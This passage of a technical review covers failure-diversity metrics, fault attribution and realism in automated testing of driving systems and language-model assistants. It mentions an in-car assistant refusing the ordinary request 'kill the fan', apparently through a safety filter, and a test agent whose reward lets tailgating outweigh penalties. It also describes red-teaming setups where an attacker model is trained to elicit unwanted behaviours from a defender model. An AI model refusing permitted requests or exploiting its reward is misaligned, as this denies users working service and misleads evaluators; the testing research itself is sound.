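The number of kinds of failure is easier to act on than an average distance between failures. To count the kinds, Bartlett and colleagues record the path of every failed run, compress the records, and sort them into $K$ groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They treat each group as one unique failure.

The count depends on how they choose $K$. For each failure, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

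$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart. Bartlett and colleagues increase $K$ only if the average score improves by at least 20%. Other studies simply take the $K$ with the highest score. Suppose the score is 0.50 with three groups, 0.55 with four and 0.58 with five. The 20% rule then reports three kinds of failure and the highest-score rule reports five, from exactly the same runs.

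How a run is recorded can matter as much. Runs end at different times, and Bartlett and colleagues pad the shorter records with zeros. In the padded record, a car that crashes early appears to jump to position zero and stay there, so the groups may partly reflect how long each run lasted.

Some testers divide the number of kinds by the number of failures to get the share of unique failures. This share can be higher for a search that finds fewer failures and fewer kinds. With one setting, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5 kinds among 31 failures of a simulated self-driving car, a share of 16%. With another, it found a median of 6 kinds among 50 failures, a share of 12%. The gap is wider for a simulated walking robot. INDAGO-Nexus typically found one failure, a share of 100%, and INDAGO typically found two of the same kind, a share of 50%, but we learn little about the robot from either result.

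The entropy that SPHINX calculates for steering commands can also measure how evenly the failures are spread over the groups. Dividing it by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of groups, gives a score between 0 and 1. A hundred failures split evenly over four groups score 1. If 97 fall in one group and one in each of the others, the score is 0.12, although the failures reach all four groups in both cases. Entropy also depends on the choice of groups, so it can't correct a bad clustering.

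### STELLAR-D

The most detailed test of a diversity objective with a language-model generator comes from researchers in Munich, mostly at BMW. Their first system, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), searched only for failures in assistants built on language models. It found on average 2.5 times as many as the methods they compared it with. But when they tested six language models with unsafe requests, STELLAR's failures reached fewer groups than those from random sampling for four of the models. For DeepSeek-V3, STELLAR reached 79% of groups and random sampling reached 89%, even though STELLAR found more failures.

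*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, STELLAR-D, which describes each test by a list of features. For a navigation assistant, these include venue type, cuisine and minimum rating, as well as politeness, slang, and disturbances such as filler words or words that speech recognition might confuse. Thirteen features allow more than 11 million combinations.

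An evolutionary algorithm recombines and alters a population of 20 such lists. For instance, it might turn an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 into an Italian bar rated 5 and a German restaurant rated 4. A language model then turns each list into a request a driver might make, and the assistant answers it.

Each answer from the navigation and car-control assistants gets two quality scores between 0 and 1. A language-model judge rates the wording of the reply, and ordinary code checks whether the assistant did what was asked, for example whether the restaurant it found is Italian. An answer fails if either score is below 0.75. For the safety tests, a judge alone decides whether an answer fails.

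The new part is an archive of earlier failures. Each test $x$ gets a further score, its distance from the closest failure in the archive $A$:

$$D(x, A) = \min_{a \in A} d(x, a)$$

where $d$ is the embedding distance between the two requests. Because the formula takes the minimum, a near copy of one archived failure scores badly however far it is from all the others. The algorithm prefers tests with low quality scores and a high distance, and a new failure enters the archive only if it is more than 0.2 away from everything already there.

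STELLAR-D also occasionally replaces the weakest members of the population with new random ones to keep the search from settling in one area. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

The experiments covered three case studies: unsafe requests to bare language models, requests for places to go, and commands to car functions such as windows and seat heating. For each of the last two, the team tested an open-source assistant and a BMW system, making five systems with the bare models counted as one. Combining these with different language models gave 18 configurations. Each method ran six times per configuration, for two hours each time. The paper reports over a million tests, but its figures of 48 days of running time and about 900 tests per run imply roughly 520,000.

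To compare diversity, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and clustered them, using both the request and the reply. They then drew equally large samples from each method and counted how many clusters each sample reached. The table gives the average number of failures per run, with the share of clusters reached in brackets:

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
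| Safety (six models) | 207 (50%) | 115 (60%) | 120 (58%) | 77 (65%) |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 (75%) | 89 (84%) | 91 (86%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 143 (98%) | 147 (99%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car control, open-source | 90 (47%) | 56 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 25 (54%) |

The methods differed little on the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype. STELLAR-DS averaged 147 failures there and random sampling 144, and every method reached 95% or 96% of the clusters.

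On the other four systems, STELLAR-DS found 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR and reached 3 to 11 percentage points more of the clusters. The paper's conclusion describes the failure rates as comparable, which seems inconsistent with these numbers. The trade-off was worst for the open-source car-control assistant, where STELLAR-DS found little more than half as many failures as STELLAR and reached only three percentage points more of the clusters.

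Random sampling did as well as STELLAR-DS on diversity, with both at 78% across the five systems. The advantage of STELLAR-DS is that it finds more failures while keeping them about as varied. On the open-source navigation assistant, it found 82% more than random sampling. On open-source car control, four-way combinatorial testing found 57 failures, more than STELLAR-DS, but reached only 28% of the clusters, so covering many combinations of inputs evidently did not lead to many kinds of failure.

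The sample size makes the gain from diversification uncertain. Each sample is only as large as the smallest set of failures that any method found, so on open-source navigation it contains roughly a third of what STELLAR found. This is a fair way to compare the variety of a typical batch, but a developer who runs STELLAR for two hours gets all the failures it finds. That full set may contain as many kinds of failure as the full set from STELLAR-DS, or more, and the table doesn't show whether it does.

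The other problem is that the archive rewards new wording and the clusters partly depend on wording, so some of the additional clusters may contain old faults in new phrasing. For BMW's prototype car-control assistant, an expert with seven years' experience of testing such assistants looked at 20 failures from each cluster and advised merging related clusters, which left six types of failure. In the most common type, the assistant carried out only some of the actions requested. In a rarer type, it refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because the verb triggered a safety filter.

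Even these six types may overlap. The published examples of unrequested changes and false confirmations contain the same reply word for word, and one request looks like a shortened version of the other, so both examples may well come from a single test.

The judge also adds some noise. Its F1 score was 0.96 for car control but only 0.71 for navigation, so some of the navigation answers it marked as failures were probably acceptable. If it consistently misclassifies one style of reply, those mistakes could form a cluster.

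### INDAGO-Nexus

INDAGO-Nexus also adds distance to the search objective, but it tests agents trained by reinforcement learning. It trains a small neural network on the agent's training records to estimate how likely a starting situation is to end in failure, so the search can score thousands of situations without running them. The search looks for situations that have a high estimated chance of failure and are far from those it has already selected.

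These goals conflict, so the search ends with a set of compromises, and the program must pick one. It can pick the situation most likely to fail or the knee point, where the two goals are best balanced. In the parking task, picking the knee point gave a median of 7 kinds of failure, while picking the situation most likely to fail gave 3 or 4, depending on the other settings. Bartlett and colleagues describe the knee point as consistently better, but in their figures for the self-driving car it gave slightly fewer kinds of failure, 5 or 5.5 compared with 6.

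The method found 40% more kinds of failure than INDAGO for parking (7 against 5) and 83% more for the self-driving car (5.5 against 3). The driving result varied a lot, with counts in the middle half of the 50 runs spanning a range of six. The method did not improve on INDAGO for the walking robot.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first driving failure in 67% less time. That figure deserves more caution, because they ran some of the driving configurations on a considerably faster computer. INDAGO's times are also puzzling, because its median time to a first failure was almost identical for the parking agent and the robot and hardly changed from run to run. This looks more like a fixed search period than a measurement of speed.

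The design is stronger than STELLAR-D's in one respect. The search rewards differences between starting situations, while the evaluation groups failures by the path the agent took. Varying the starting situation therefore doesn't improve the evaluation result if the agent crashes the same way every time.

### Scoring danger and diversity together

An annual competition for drone-testing tools ranks them by the danger and diversity of their tests combined, and has changed how it does this twice. The tools place box-shaped obstacles along a planned flight and try to make the drone's avoidance software fly too close to them. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) describe the competition's rules from three years and score their own tool under each set. Their tool uses a neural network to predict how close the drone will come to the obstacles,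 and doesn't use a language model.

In every year, a run earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points up to 1 metre and 1 point up to 1.5 metres. A test's score is

$$\frac{10 \times \text{average points}}{(\text{number of obstacles})^2 \times \text{flight time in minutes}}$$

so a dangerous test with two obstacles and a four-minute flight scores $50/16$, or about 3.1.

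In 2024 the organisers multiplied each tool's total score by the share of its tests that were not similar to any other test. Two tests counted as similar if the dynamic time warping distance between their flight paths was below 75. If 8 of 20 tests were similar, the tool lost 40% of its score. This prevents a tool from winning by repeating one dangerous test twenty times, but the cutoff counts two tests as similar at a distance of 74 and as different at 76.

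In 2025 the organisers ranked the tools separately for danger and diversity, and gave danger three quarters of the weight. They based diversity on the Jaccard formula, dividing the area where two tests overlap by their combined area. For 2026 they gave half the weight to danger, a quarter to the variety of the obstacles and a quarter to the variety of the flight paths.

The 2026 results show why the split matters. Shrinah and colleagues' tool ranked first for obstacle variety on all three missions. For the variety of flight paths it came third once and last twice, out of four tools. The next table recalculates the ranking with all the diversity weight on one measure. Lower numbers are better:

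| Tool | 2026 rules | Obstacles only | Flight paths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 6.50 | 4.50 | 8.50 |
| TLQD | 8.25 | 9.50 | 7.00 |
| Surrealist | 9.75 | 10.50 | 9.00 |

Shrinah and colleagues' tool would rank first if only the variety of obstacles counted, and third if only the variety of flight paths did. The obstacle measure may partly explain this. It divides the total area the obstacles cover by the average area of one obstacle, then adds a bonus for varied sizes. Small obstacles seldom overlap, so they score well. But Shrinah and colleagues suspect that their small obstacles also made the drone deviate only slightly from its route, which would make the flight paths similar.

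Ranks also have a weakness, because they discard the size of each lead. On one mission, TLQD scored 39.6 for the variety of its flight paths, and the next three tools scored between 2.4 and 4.3. In the ranking, the gap between first and second place counted for no more than the gap between third and fourth. Surrealist came second without producing any dangerous tests on that mission. The competition measures the variety of all the tests it scores, including those the drone passes, so its diversity scores do not measure how varied the failures are.

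### Why rewarding success narrows the output

STELLAR leaves its language model unchanged and searches over the features it gives to the model. Developers can also train the generator, rewarding it whenever a test succeeds. This is common in red teaming, where testers probe a language model for unsafe answers. Tava's two studies measure how this training affects the variety of the tests.

In both, a model called the attacker writes 16 test inputs for each of 96 unwanted behaviours. Another model, the defender, answers them, and a third model judges whether the behaviour occurred. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Training then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group of 16:

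$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Inputs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success that nearly copies another gets the same +1.7 as an original one, and an original idea that narrowly fails is discouraged like any other failure.

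Tava measures diversity retention, which is the average embedding distance between inputs for the same behaviour, divided by its value before training. In the earlier study, three training runs ended with retention between 0.61 and 0.63. During those runs, the attackers' first attempt went from almost never working to working for between 58% and 85% of behaviours.

The later study asks where the narrowing comes from. One possibility is that the defender learns to resist most approaches and leaves the attacker with only a few that work. If so, an attacker that faces a frozen defender, one that never learns, should keep its variety. The results were:

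| Training | Retention after 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Co-trained, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner against the frozen defender than against the co-trained one, but after 24 updates there was little difference between the two. A defender that keeps learning seems to delay the narrowing without preventing it. The range narrowed later still when the attacker learned more slowly, but those attackers were also less successful, so they had not progressed as far.

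Each row comes from a single training run, and runs vary. The frozen and co-trained runs had identical settings for the first two attacker updates, but their retention already differed by 0.16 after them. After 12 updates, the gap was 0.395. Four runs with a learning defender, three of them from the earlier study, had retention between 0.70 and 0.89 at that point, so the frozen run's 0.496 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

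Several measurements suggest that the reward narrows the range of inputs. From the first batch onwards, successful inputs resembled one another more than inputs in the full set did. Over the first 12 updates, an input whose closest match in the previous batch had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other inputs. Late in training, more than 80% of the inputs began with the same four words in both the frozen and the co-trained run. Tava describes this only as an association. Showing causation would require changing the reward, for instance by adding a bonus for novelty, which neither study does.

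Part of the decline comes from the measure, because the inputs grew to between 1.4 and 1.9 times their original length, and longer texts tend to have smaller embedding distances. Comparing only texts of similar length raises the final figure from 0.519 to 0.57 for the frozen defender and from 0.552 to 0.68 for the co-trained one, both still well below 1.

Counting categories would have missed some of the narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, the inputs spread more evenly over a fixed list of strategies, which would count as greater diversity by that measure. But within each strategy, the average distance between inputs for the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

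Training a generator to pursue many goals does not remove the problem, because the reward may still not account for variety within each goal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) give the lowest reward to output that cannot be parsed, a slightly higher one to a well-formed test that fails, and the highest to one that succeeds. The model gets no extra reward for writing a test unlike its previous ones. The researchers try to add variety through more than 36,000 training prompts built from different examples of each goal. They check the result by calculating the average embedding similarity between tests for the same goal, but here too, rewording and length can change the figure.

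## Whether the tested system was at fault

A search can find a hundred very different collisions and still show little about the tested car if other drivers caused all of them. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway. In the 5-metre cut-in from the first section, a car travelling at 22 metres per second pulls in too close for braking to prevent a collision. In a second crash, a car 50 metres ahead in the same lane brakes from 25 metres per second, and the tested car drives into it. Only the second crash shows a weakness in the tested car, because a driver who braked promptly would have stopped in time.

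### Rules based on the type of collision

The simplest rules depend only on how the vehicles collided. The driving benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adapts its rules from an earlier benchmark, nuPlan. The tested car is not at fault if it was standing still, or if another car hit it from behind while it was keeping its lane. It is at fault if it drove into a stationary car or a car ahead. These rules need no assumptions about braking or reaction times, but under them the tested car is at fault in both motorway crashes. They also treat a car as not at fault if it stops on a motorway for no reason and is hit from behind.

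A language-model generator can apply a rule like this before it writes anything. Parashar and Fan instruct their model not to write scenarios in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind or the two collide head-on. This saves simulations, but it also removes some crashes that the tested car could have prevented. For example, they tell the model to avoid scenarios in which an oncoming driver misjudges the gap and turns left across the tested car's path, but a car that brakes early enough can avoid some of those collisions.

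The judges in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* also do not blame the tested car when another car hits it from behind. Scenarios in which a following car accelerates into the tested car therefore need a separate criterion.

### Safe-distance rules

A safe-distance rule checks whether the other car left enough room when it began its manoeuvre. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, build a test generator around such a rule. It uses reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, with no language model. Their safe distance for a car following another in the same lane is

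$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min}$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $b_f$ and $b_l$ are how hard each can brake, $\tau$ is the follower's reaction time and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest acceptable gap. The first two terms are the distances the cars need to stop.

Humeniuk and colleagues set both braking rates to 5 metres per second squared, the reaction time to 0.2 seconds and the smallest gap to 5 metres. A follower travelling at 30 metres per second then needs 90 metres to stop, which is 27.5 metres more than a leader travelling at 25. The follower also covers 6 metres before it reacts. Adding the 5-metre gap gives a required distance of 38.5 metres. The leader in the second crash was 50 metres ahead, so it had left enough room.

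When a run ends in a collision, DYNASTO discards it if any of three things happened beforehand:

- The other car changed lanes in front of the tested car at less than the safe distance.
- The other car was ahead in the same lane and braked at less than the safe distance.
- The other car was behind in the same lane and accelerated.

The first two rules use the distance when the manoeuvre began. This is essential because the gap always falls below the safe distance before a crash. A separate formula covers sideways distance, and a car that cuts in from directly alongside always breaks it.

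As written, the rules cover the entire run before the collision, so an early offence by the other car can excuse a later mistake by the tested car. Suppose the other car brakes too close in front, the tested car avoids hitting it, and ten seconds later the tested car changes lanes into it. The rules would discard that crash, although the tested car caused it.

The same rules determine the reward for the reinforcement-learning agent that drives the other car. At the end of a run with a collision, the agent receives

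$$R_{\text{end}} = \begin{cases} 30 & \text{if the collision is valid} \\ -(d_{\text{safe}} - d)/5 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the actual distance at the start of the unsafe manoeuvre. If the agent cuts in at 20 metres when the safe distance is 38.5, the crash costs it 3.7 points. It also earns a small reward at every step for being closer than the safe distance, which at 20 metres comes to 0.48. Only valid crashes earn the 30 points, but eight steps of tailgating would more than cover the penalty for this invalid one. (A later section deals with agents that exploit their rewards.)

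The agent trains for 3,000 of the 4,000 test runs. In the remaining 1,000, an evolutionary search replays the agent's recorded actions from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, while the tested car still responds for itself. With the same total number of runs, the combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the reinforcement-learning agent alone. One passage reports a gain of about 78% for the second of the two driving systems tested. The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same definition of a valid failure and were rewarded for meeting it.

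An older reinforcement-learning tester, which rewards all collisions equally, found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search, although the search could not react to the tested car. Humeniuk and colleagues think this is because the older tester did not specifically target valid failures.

The full method found about 200 distinct failures for each driving system, which the team grouped into about 12 modes. They wrote each run as a sequence of events, such as "other car cuts in, other car brakes, collision", and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar sequences. In recordings from the groups, the team saw failures that a developer could work on: the tested car changed lanes into a neighbouring car, failed to brake for a slowing one, and merged too closely in front of another.

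Both driving systems were small neural networks in a two-dimensional simulator with one other car, so the number of failures is weak evidence about commercial systems. The validity rules are easier to transfer because they need only recorded positions, speeds and accelerations. A tester could apply them to runs that a language model wrote, but would have to extend them for scenarios with more cars, because one car can leave a safe gap while another blocks the way out.

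### Room to stop or swerve

Teach-to-Crash, the closed-loop generator with a Student and a Teacher model, produces scenarios with two other cars. Ghazal and colleagues judge its collisions afterwards by sampling the tested car's situation during the last two seconds before impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

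$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the assumed maximum braking. At 60 miles per hour the stopping distance is 57 metres, and at 48 it is 37. The table shows the share of collisions that each generator's scenarios produced and the test classed as avoidable:

| | Tested car at 60 mph | Tested car at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.80% | 80.27% |
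| PAFOT | 30.91% | 30.80% |
| ChatScene | 23.56% | 78.65% |

Ghazal and colleagues report an average of 60.04% for Teach-to-Crash, but this average describes neither setup well and makes the method's lead look firmer than it is. At 60 miles per hour, the Teach-to-Crash figure had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across runs, so its lead over PAFOT could be due to chance. At 48 miles per hour, it is less than 2 points ahead of ChatScene. Teach-to-Crash has a clearer lead at the lower speed in avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios (73 against ChatScene's 59), because more of its scenarios end in a collision.

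The shorter stopping distance at the lower speed makes the test easier to pass, but it cannot fully explain the jump from 40% to 80%, since PAFOT's rate did not change. The driving system also affects the result. With a learning-based controller in place of the simulator's autopilot, 84.06% of Teach-to-Crash's collisions in the faster setup counted as avoidable. Teach-to-Crash also prompts the Student for avoidable collisions and shows it which recent ones passed the test, so the method was partly searching for what the test measures.

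Ghazal and colleagues warn that they chose the thresholds themselves rather than taking them from a validated standard. They describe the result as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable weakness. The formula leaves out reaction time and requires room for a complete stop even when the car ahead is still moving.

### Replaying the crash with a different driver

Simulation allows a more direct test: rerunning the moments before a crash with the car driven differently. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind each collision by two seconds. They first try up to 100 other settings of the same driving software. If none avoids the collision, they hand the car to a policy trained to choose the action least likely to end in a crash. The other cars respond to what the car does,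 which they could not do in a fixed recording.

This study predates language-model generators, and its traffic came from 50 reinforcement-learning policies chosen for their varied behaviour. Of 388 collisions at two simulated junctions, new settings avoided 177 and the safer policy another 116, which left 95 that neither could avoid. The first group is particularly useful because the new settings are a possible repair. In one case, the car ahead stopped at a corner. The tested car braked, then accelerated and hit it, because its software considered only vehicles within a narrow angle. A wider angle should have prevented the crash, though it might cause problems elsewhere.

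Going back two seconds may not be enough. If a car takes a blind bend too fast and meets a queue of traffic, two seconds before impact may already be too late to avoid the collision. The test would then classify the crash as unavoidable, although the mistake was taking the bend too fast. Ghazal and colleagues' test has the same limit. Nishiyama and colleagues also advise against using their method on near misses. In many of their near misses, the tested car was already giving way to a driver who turned without slowing down, so it had nothing to correct.

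The replacement can also be a standard driver model. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model of a careful and competent driver from United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. This driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared and never steers away from the original path. The paper attributes a crash to the tested car if this driver would have avoided it.

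One generator that uses no language model produced 408 collisions in city traffic, and its developers attribute 88.7% of them to the tested car. The shares for three earlier generators, also without language models, were 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8%, although the last is based on only about 29 collisions. A high collision count can therefore consist mostly of crashes that a careful driver could not have prevented by braking.

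Xiao and colleagues say they built attribution into their generator, but their published reward has no term for it. They reward the generator for approaching and hitting the tested car, and check attribution afterwards. Their high rate may come more from the plausible driving the generator learned first, since its cars almost never exceeded the acceleration limits.

They also argue that 88.7% is a lower bound, because a driver who could steer would avoid at least as many crashes. There is some doubt about this, because the replay takes the tested car's original speed at each moment and subtracts the speed that the reference driver's braking would remove. If the tested car was already braking at 4 metres per second squared and the reference driver brakes at 6, the replayed car slows at 10, well above the reference driver's own limit. Some of the crashes avoided in the replay may therefore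 have been unavoidable. Leaving out steering biases the result in the other direction, probably most at roundabouts, where braking is often not the best response and the attributed share fell to 57.5%.

A reference driver of this kind also knows exactly where the other vehicle is. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) accounts for visibility by counting a collision as avoidable only if the tested car's sensors detected the other object long enough beforehand. This is reasonable when the other object was a car hidden behind a building. But the criterion also counts a collision as unavoidable when the sensors were late because they were badly placed, which is a defect in the tested car.

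### Whether any solution existed

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that tests an agent without access to its internals. AIProbe generates varied tasks. For each one, a planner first searches in the simulator for any sequence of actions that completes the task safely, and then the agent attempts it. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner finds that the task cannot be completed safely, AIProbe records an environment error.

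The benefit is clearest in a simple grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. The agent failed about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, but the planner showed that lava blocked every route in every task it failed, so the agent had solved every task that could be solved.

To test language-model generation, Mehta and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a description of each agent. They asked it for 10,000 tasks that the agent would probably fail. The table compares these with tasks from AIProbe's own sampling method, which spreads its choices evenly over the range of each parameter:

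| | Sampled: impossible | Sampled: agent errors | GPT-4o: all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | 6,815 | 0 | 8,793 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 25 | 263 | 4,890 |
| Three cooperating agents | 48 | 98 | 137 |
| Flappy Bird (a video game) | 933 | 268 | 7,885 |

In two of the four cases, GPT-4o's tasks produced many more failures than the sampled tasks but reached fewer of the possible states. In the aircraft task, they reached about one eightieth as many states. In Flappy Bird, they reached 62% of the states, while the sampled tasks reached nearly 100%.

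Mehta and colleagues say that they checked GPT-4o's tasks with the planner, but their results do not separate agent errors from impossible tasks. In the lava grid, the agent had solved every solvable task in the sampled set, so most of the 8,793 failures probably came from grids with no safe route. A language model asked to write tasks that an agent will fail can simply write impossible ones. For aircraft, where only 25 of the sampled tasks were impossible, the 4,890 failures could be real agent errors or more impossible tasks.

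The aircraft figures need some caution because the paper's counts of failures on sampled tasks disagree. It gives 54 in one comparison and 483 in another, while the two categories in its table add up to 288.

A planner can also run out of time before it classifies a task, as happened on about 7,700 of the 10,000 Flappy Bird tasks. When Mehta and colleagues compared two planners with a 30-minute limit, theirs classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible. A plain exhaustive search confirmed only 20, because it timed out on most of the rest. Their planner also cannot handle simulators with any randomness, so they had to leave out a walking robot. Many driving simulations would be difficult for the same reason.

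Even a perfect planner sets a different standard from a competent driver, because it can try an action, see how the simulator responds, and go back. For the cut-in at 5 metres, it could discover that slowing down ten seconds earlier avoids the crash. AIProbe would then attribute the crash to the tested car because it didn't predict the cut-in. The method is most informative when the planner fails, since a task with no solution can't be used to judge the agent.

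### The same crash under different criteria

These criteria can give different answers even for ordinary crashes. The next table covers the two cases from the start of this section and a third, the first section's cut-in at 20 metres, where the other car is travelling at 22 metres per second and gentle braking would be enough to avoid a crash. The assumptions are that the road is otherwise empty, and that the tested car never brakes and has no room to swerve.

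| Criterion | Cut-in at 5 m | Cut-in at 20 m | Braking from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of collision (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*) | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Safe distance (Humeniuk and colleagues) | Discarded | Discarded | Valid |
| Room to stop (Ghazal and colleagues) | Avoidable | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| Driver who reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at 6 m/s² | Unavoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |

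Only the last row matches common sense in all three cases. The safe-distance rule discards the cut-in at 20 metres because it requires a gap of 52.6 metres, which allows for the other car braking to a standstill. In this scenario the other car never does that, and the tested car needs to slow by only 8 metres per second.

The third row assumes that "clear distance ahead" means the distance to the nearest vehicle in the lane. The cut-in at 5 metres leads to a crash in about 0.6 seconds, so two seconds before impact the lane was still empty and the test wrongly counts the crash as avoidable. The cut-in at 20 metres takes 2.5 seconds to become a crash, so the other car is in the lane throughout the two-second window, there is never room for a full stop, and the test wrongly counts the crash as unavoidable. On the wide roads that Ghazal and colleagues used, free space at the side may often have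 changed the result for the 20-metre cut-in, but it would not correct the error for the 5-metre one.

### Assumed reaction times and braking

The same method can produce different verdicts when the assumed values differ. Humeniuk and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, partly based on a market research article, while an earlier tester whose formula they follow assumed no reaction time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalises the same standard that DYNASTO draws on, uses 0.6 seconds. It assumes that the follower brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the leader at 8, and that the follower may still be accelerating before it reacts. These values roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour.

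For a follower at 30 metres per second and a leader at 25, these assumptions give a safe distance of about 71 metres, compared with DYNASTO's 38.5. The second motorway crash had a gap of 50 metres, so whether it counts as a valid failure or is discarded depends on which set of values is used.

Road conditions matter at least as much. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on flat, dry pavement. If both cars can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, DYNASTO's formula gives a safe distance of 148.5 metres. A language model that adds ice to a scenario can therefore make a fair test unfair without changing the cars' positions, unless the validity check also uses the new road surface.

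Xiao and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference affects a whole set of results. They judged the same 408 collisions by three models of safe driving and found 2.9%, 11.3% or 20.3% unpreventable, depending on the model. Under all three models, the tested car could have prevented 73.8% of the collisions and could not have prevented 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the judgment depends on the model. They recommend reporting this variation, which seems right, since a single percentage hides it.

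Developers can also measure reaction times. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving system Autoware reacted to a cut-in within 0.7 seconds in all 108 runs. In 98 of them, it was already braking when timing began. A tester who assumed a reaction time of 0.75 seconds for Autoware would excuse some collisions that it can react quickly enough to avoid.

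### What a strict rule throws away

Autoware did not collide in any of those 108 runs, even though some began with a time to collision as short as 0.32 seconds. DYNASTO's formula classifies every cut-in that close as unsafe, whatever the speeds. If another driving system had crashed in the same runs, the rule would have discarded the crashes, and its developer would not have learned that Autoware could avoid them.

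Real drivers also break these rules often. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed about 14 million data points from recorded traffic and found that only a little over half of drivers kept strictly to its safe-distance rule. Most of the others broke it by moderate amounts, and some of the most extreme cases were detection errors. A test set that excludes every unsafe gap therefore leaves out situations that a deployed car will meet every day. Collision avoidance systems exist partly to make up for other people's mistakes, so it makes little sense to test them only with drivers who make none.

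A tester can keep the discarded crashes in a separate group instead of deleting them. Some may be avoidable under another criterion, and others may show how well the car limits the damage. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. After a half-second delay, it would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, but the road allows only 8. If the car brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, with a fifth of its original energy. If it doesn't brake, it will hit at 20. Both responses get the same verdict under every criterion based on avoidability, although the difference in speed could decide whether the passengers survive.

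Fault counts can also mislead when developers compare systems. Mehta and colleagues deliberately damaged the aircraft controller, for example by hiding its distance from the other aircraft, and found between 96 and 125 agent errors in the damaged versions, compared with 263 in the undamaged one. With the damaged controllers, the aircraft flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to take it out of the other aircraft's way.

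## Whether the situation could occur

A collision that a competent driver would have avoided is still weak evidence about road safety if the situation behind it could never arise. Researchers call this question realism, but they mean different things by it. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LD-Scene*, count how often simulated vehicles leave the road, among other things. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, define realism as similarity to recorded crashes. Three separate words make such results easier to weigh:

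- A scenario is possible if everything in it obeys the laws of physics.
- It is plausible if real people might behave as the people in it do.
- A set of scenarios is representative if each kind of situation appears in it as often as in real traffic.

Some checks treat illegal scenarios as implausible. SPHINX, for example, rejects scenarios that violate traffic rules. This is too strict, because people speed, run red lights and occasionally enter a motorway the wrong way. Peng and colleagues include vehicles driving against traffic, and consider such scenarios crucial because they are hard for driving systems to anticipate.

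A good stress test usually includes rare situations more often than they occur in real traffic. Suppose a mattress lies in a car's lane once in every 10 million kilometres. A thousand kilometres of representative simulated traffic would almost certainly contain no mattress, so a tester who wants to know how the car reacts has to add one. If the car has plenty of time to stop but drives into the mattress anyway, the developer has found a fault worth repairing. Including fifty mattresses in the test set would mislead only someone who used the set to estimate a crash rate or to decide which fault to repair first. But if a scenario is impossible, the developer may spend weeks repairing behaviour that could never occur on a road.

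### Limits on motion

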